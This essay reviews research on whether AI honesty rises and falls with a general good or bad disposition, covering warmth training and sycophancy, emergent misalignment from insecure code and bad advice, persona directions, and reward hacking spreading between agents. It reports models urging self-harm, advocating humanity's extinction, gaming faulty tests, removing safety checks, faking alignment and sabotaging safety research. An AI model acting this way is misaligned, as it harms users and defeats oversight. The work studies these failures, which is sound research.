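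Training that rewards accuracy as well as warmth might make a model warmer without making it more likely to agree with false beliefs. Suppose a user believes that coughing stops heart attacks. Graders scoring replies for warmth give 9 points to a sympathetic reply that agrees with him, 8 to a sympathetic correction and 3 to a blunt correction. Training for warmth alone favours the reply that agrees. If a correct answer earns 2 extra points, the sympathetic correction scores highest, with 10 points to 9 for the reply that agrees and 5 for the blunt correction.

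Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together in this way, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They accept that large companies may already use more careful methods than theirs, and they leave open whether such methods can preserve both qualities. But they expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple training like the study's. Accuracy also dropped when they only instructed models to be warm, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to one training method.

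Joint training is harder when answers can't be checked. Graders can look up whether coughing stops a heart attack, but not whether a user was right to stop speaking to her sister. The researchers found early signs that warm models also side with users too readily in personal matters like this. If graders prefer comforting replies in these cases, they may reward sycophancy without noticing.

The developer's reply is plausible as a claim about what training could achieve, since nothing in the evidence shows that a warm model has to be dishonest. But it doesn't support the idea of a general factor, because developers wouldn't need to reward warmth and honesty separately if warmth led to honesty.

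## Does a model's honesty rise and fall with a general good or bad disposition?

Training a model to be warmer doesn't make it more honest, so a single factor probably doesn't explain all of a model's good qualities. Honesty could still be part of a narrower factor of good and bad character. This is partly true in people, since those who exploit others also tend to be callous and spiteful. To test whether this is also true of models, researchers train a model to behave badly in one specific way, then check whether it becomes malicious or deceitful in situations unrelated to the training.

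### From insecure code to malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

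Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, along with correct and incorrect answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the different sets of answers and gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

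The copies trained on incorrect answers gave misaligned replies, and those trained on correct answers didn't. When a user wanted to make money fast, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Further training alone can't explain the difference, because both kinds of copy had the same amount.

Training on good examples also reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took a copy of the model that had become malicious after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1 per cent of its replies were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, lowered the figure to 0.5 per cent. This improvement across fields is what we would expect if one disposition lies behind many kinds of conduct.

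Not every model reacts this way. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect in GPT-4o but consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had nearly finished learning the narrow task. With medical training, stopping early kept the effect from spreading to untruthfulness in 67 per cent of cases.

Surface features of the training data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. The quick recovery at OpenAI may also have depended on such surface features.

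### Evidence for a shared direction

As well as steering a model by adding a direction to its activations, researchers can remove a direction to see whether a kind of behaviour depends on it. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1, removing v gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v measures how far the activations point along v. Suppose a model had only two activations, 3 and 4, and v pointed along the first. Removing v would leave 0 and 4.

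Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million components, each with its own direction. They looked for components that had become more active after bad training, then tested which ones affected behaviour. The component with the strongest effect normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious replies, and subtracting it from the activations of the badly trained copies suppressed them.

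Researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones, from its original training text. A bad character would give bad advice, so strengthening that character helps the model reproduce the bad advice. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

Other studies have found overlap inside badly trained models:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing one direction throughout a model cut its misaligned replies from 17 to 0.25 per cent.
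- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately trained versions of one small model. Three of the five most important attention heads, the parts that carry information between words, were the same in all three.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training shifted a model's activations in partly the same way on training questions and on unrelated ones.

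This is good evidence that different kinds of bad training act on something they share. But in the work on shared directions, the badly trained versions all started from the same model, which may be why they resemble one another. Training also changes more than this direction. When researchers removed the direction only from the changes training made to the model, misaligned replies fell from 17 to just 13 per cent. And a shared direction for malice could exist even if lying doesn't depend on it.

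### Do badly trained models lie more?

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on good or bad answers. They then tested the copies for lying with the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and scored honesty from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Type of pressure | Honesty after good answers | Honesty after bad answers |
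|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Private facts that the model has a reason to misstate | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Medical advice | Private facts that the model has a reason to misstate | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Computer code | Requests for disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

Not all the results were this clear. Training on bad mathematics did not make the model less honest in response to requests for disinformation. On another test, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning, the deception rate was 34 per cent after training on severely wrong medical advice and 22 per cent after training on good medical advice. But after training on severely insecure code it was 27 per cent, the same as before training.

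A small amount of bad data could be enough to lower a model's honesty. When Hu and colleagues included 1 per cent bad medical answers in otherwise ordinary training data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty fell by a quarter, while Llama's fell by only 8 per cent.

These results show that honesty often falls after bad training, but not whether other good conduct falls along with it. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and tested all 104 resulting versions for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy, abuse and hostility to human control. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data.

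If r is how often a model misbehaved before training and r′ is how often it did so afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model whose deception rate rises from 60 to 80 per cent scores 0.5, because 80 is halfway between 60 and the worst possible result, 100. After training on bad answers, the average score across all eight behaviours was 0.23, and deception rose most, at 0.43. After training on good answers, mostly to the same questions, the average was −0.02.

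### One factor or two?

Models that became worse in one respect usually became worse in the others. A single component explained 77.5 per cent of the variation in the scores, and all eight behaviours loaded positively on it. Domingues and colleagues also calculated how many independent dimensions the scores amount to, by squaring each component's share of the variation, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the total:

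1 / (.775² + .098² + .041² + …) = 1.63

The result would be 1 if all eight behaviours moved together and 8 if they were unrelated. This is the strongest evidence for a general factor of bad conduct in models.

However, some of it may only show that some models are easier to change than others. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before the analysis, so the component mostly reflects differences between models. Suppose bad training has two unrelated effects on one model, raising malice by 0.4 and deception by 0.6. A second model that learns only a tenth as much will change by 0.04 and 0.06. Malice and deception will then be perfectly correlated across the two models, but only because one learned more than the other. One of the eight models, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, perhaps because the training method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

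The proportionality test used earlier for people can also be applied to models. If one factor produces all the changes and has the same loadings in every model, the ratio of deception to any other misbehaviour should not vary between models. The table compares deception with hostility to human control, which covers answers that favour AI systems gaining power or escaping oversight.

| Model | Average of all eight behaviours | Hostility to human control | Deception | Deception divided by hostility |
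|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | – |

The ratio varies widely between models. Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but hardly more hostile. The scoring exaggerates this, because that model already deceived in 70 per cent of cases and had little room to get worse. But the ratios of the raw percentage-point changes still range from 0.6 to 1.9. This isn't decisive evidence against a single factor, because different models could have different loadings on it.

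Two other results suggest that deception is partly separate from a general bad disposition. The second-largest component explained 9.8 per cent of the variation and consisted mostly of deception. Training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31 on average, although the models gave no misaligned replies to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues use to detect malice.

The measure of deception has weaknesses. Domingues and colleagues took the questions from MASK but compared the answers with a reference answer instead of each model's own belief, so some of the "lies" may be mistakes. Bad training lowered the models' ability-test scores by only about 1.4 points, though, which is too little to explain the whole rise in deception. The two AI graders also agreed only modestly with a human about which answers were deceptive (.44 and .36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

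### Cheating without malice

Some training makes models more deceptive without making them noticeably malicious. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by changing the tests meant to check a program. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of such cheating. They also studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80 per cent of its programming tasks.

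Neither model gave any misaligned replies on the main test. But both more often answered confidently when they lacked the tools needed to answer a question, and both more often removed safety checks when this helped them reach a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events that happened after its training data ended.

Evidence from inside the model also suggests that deception about tools depends on something other than the malice that bad advice brings out. Wang and colleagues found a direction that is active when one character deceives another. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model more likely to give answers that depended on unavailable tools, while adding the toxic persona direction did not.

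Anthropic's study of reward hacking (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) found a wider effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models in that study that learned to cheat in training went on to fake good behaviour, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny also found broad misbehaviour when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Their evaluations included scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague, so they may have detected misconduct that OpenAI's 44 prompts missed.

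But the spread depended on how the researchers presented the cheating. In some runs, the instructions during training described reward hacking as acceptable. These models still learned to cheat, but on the other tests they behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. The damage to a model's conduct elsewhere seems to depend on whether it has learned to associate cheating with bad character. The cheating itself can't be the cause, because it was the same in both cases. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tested.

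They also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, with about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but learning to cheat made it more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its scores on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The model's stated opinion of cheating therefore poorly predicted how cheating would affect it, just as questionnaire answers poorly predict what models do.

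### Cheating that spreads between agents

Models can also start cheating without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The agents had instructions not to write code that merely fitted the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

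When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could see a record of their teammates' work. If the record showed that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent if it showed only honest work. Acceptance seems to have acted as permission. In a later experiment, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

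Some of the cheating carried over when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted", cheating reached 30 per cent on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

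A lasting change of disposition can't explain this, because the models' internal settings stayed the same. The agents were responding to their input. The carry-over was also narrow, since the new task was another programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid didn't check whether the agents became more malicious or told more lies in conversation.

Lasting differences between models still mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so the high rates of cheating may not apply to other models. Kleinlogel and colleagues found a similar contrast among students, where immoral cues led to more cheating only among those low in Honesty-Humility.

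### Can malice, flattery and invention change separately?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues identified "persona vectors". According to Liu and colleagues, these are separate directions for malice, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), which researchers can use to monitor a model or change its behaviour. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines the three traits very differently from one another. Malice is a wish to make people suffer, sycophancy is putting the user's satisfaction first through praise and agreement, and hallucination is making up details to seem knowledgeable.

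Wang and colleagues also found that different directions produce different faults. The toxic persona direction led GPT-4o to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors, while a direction linked to sarcasm did lead to such errors. The faults also varied with the kind of bad training. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

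However, the steering experiments by Liu and colleagues showed that separate directions don't guarantee separate behaviour. Training a model in one trait and measuring the others is more informative.

Domingues and colleagues trained models on datasets designed to teach sycophancy and hallucination, and left the trained behaviour out of the results. The average score for the remaining behaviours was 0.33 after sycophancy training and 0.31 after hallucination training, more than twice the effect of training on bad financial advice. Models that learned to flatter users or invent facts also became worse in other ways, as we would expect if there were a general factor.

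Friendliness alone doesn't seem to have this effect. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm became more sycophantic, but they were about as likely as before to refuse harmful requests. The wider damage may instead come from learning to please people with falsehoods. This comparison is tentative, because the two teams used different models, data and tests. Training one copy of a model on warm, truthful replies and another on warm, false ones would be a better test.

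### How far the comparison with people holds

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, looked for an overlap between dark traits in models, like the one that led psychologists to propose the Dark Factor in people. They first gave 318 people questionnaires on the three Dark Triad traits, along with moral dilemmas and a game in which participants could lie for profit. A tendency to respond to other people's suffering with inappropriate feelings, such as pleasure, connected the three traits most closely.

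They then trained models on answers to personality questionnaires. As few as 36 items were enough to make the models' behaviour on other tests resemble that of people with dark traits. So a model that learns to describe itself as manipulative or callous also takes on related behaviour that its training didn't include.

That fits the evidence from bad code and bad advice, where malice and deception usually increased together. But models may resemble people in this way because they learned from what people have written. Stories and news reports often describe characters who are both cruel and deceitful, and a model that imitates such a character will show both qualities, whatever links the two in people. The toxic persona direction supports this explanation, because it responds to the words of such characters. The term "Dark Factor" is therefore only an analogy when applied to models.

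There is better evidence that malice goes with dishonesty more reliably than warmth goes with honesty, in both people and models. People who exploit others tend to be callous, but compassion adds little to predictions of who shares money fairly. Bad training usually makes models more malicious and more deceptive, while training them to be warm makes them friendlier but less accurate.

Excuses may work differently in people and models. In people, beliefs that justify harm are part of the Dark Factor. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, however, telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable kept its other behaviour from getting worse. The model had permission from whoever set the task, whereas people high in the Dark Factor make their own excuses. A closer comparison would test whether a model that learned to invent its own justifications for cheating also began to behave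 worse elsewhere.
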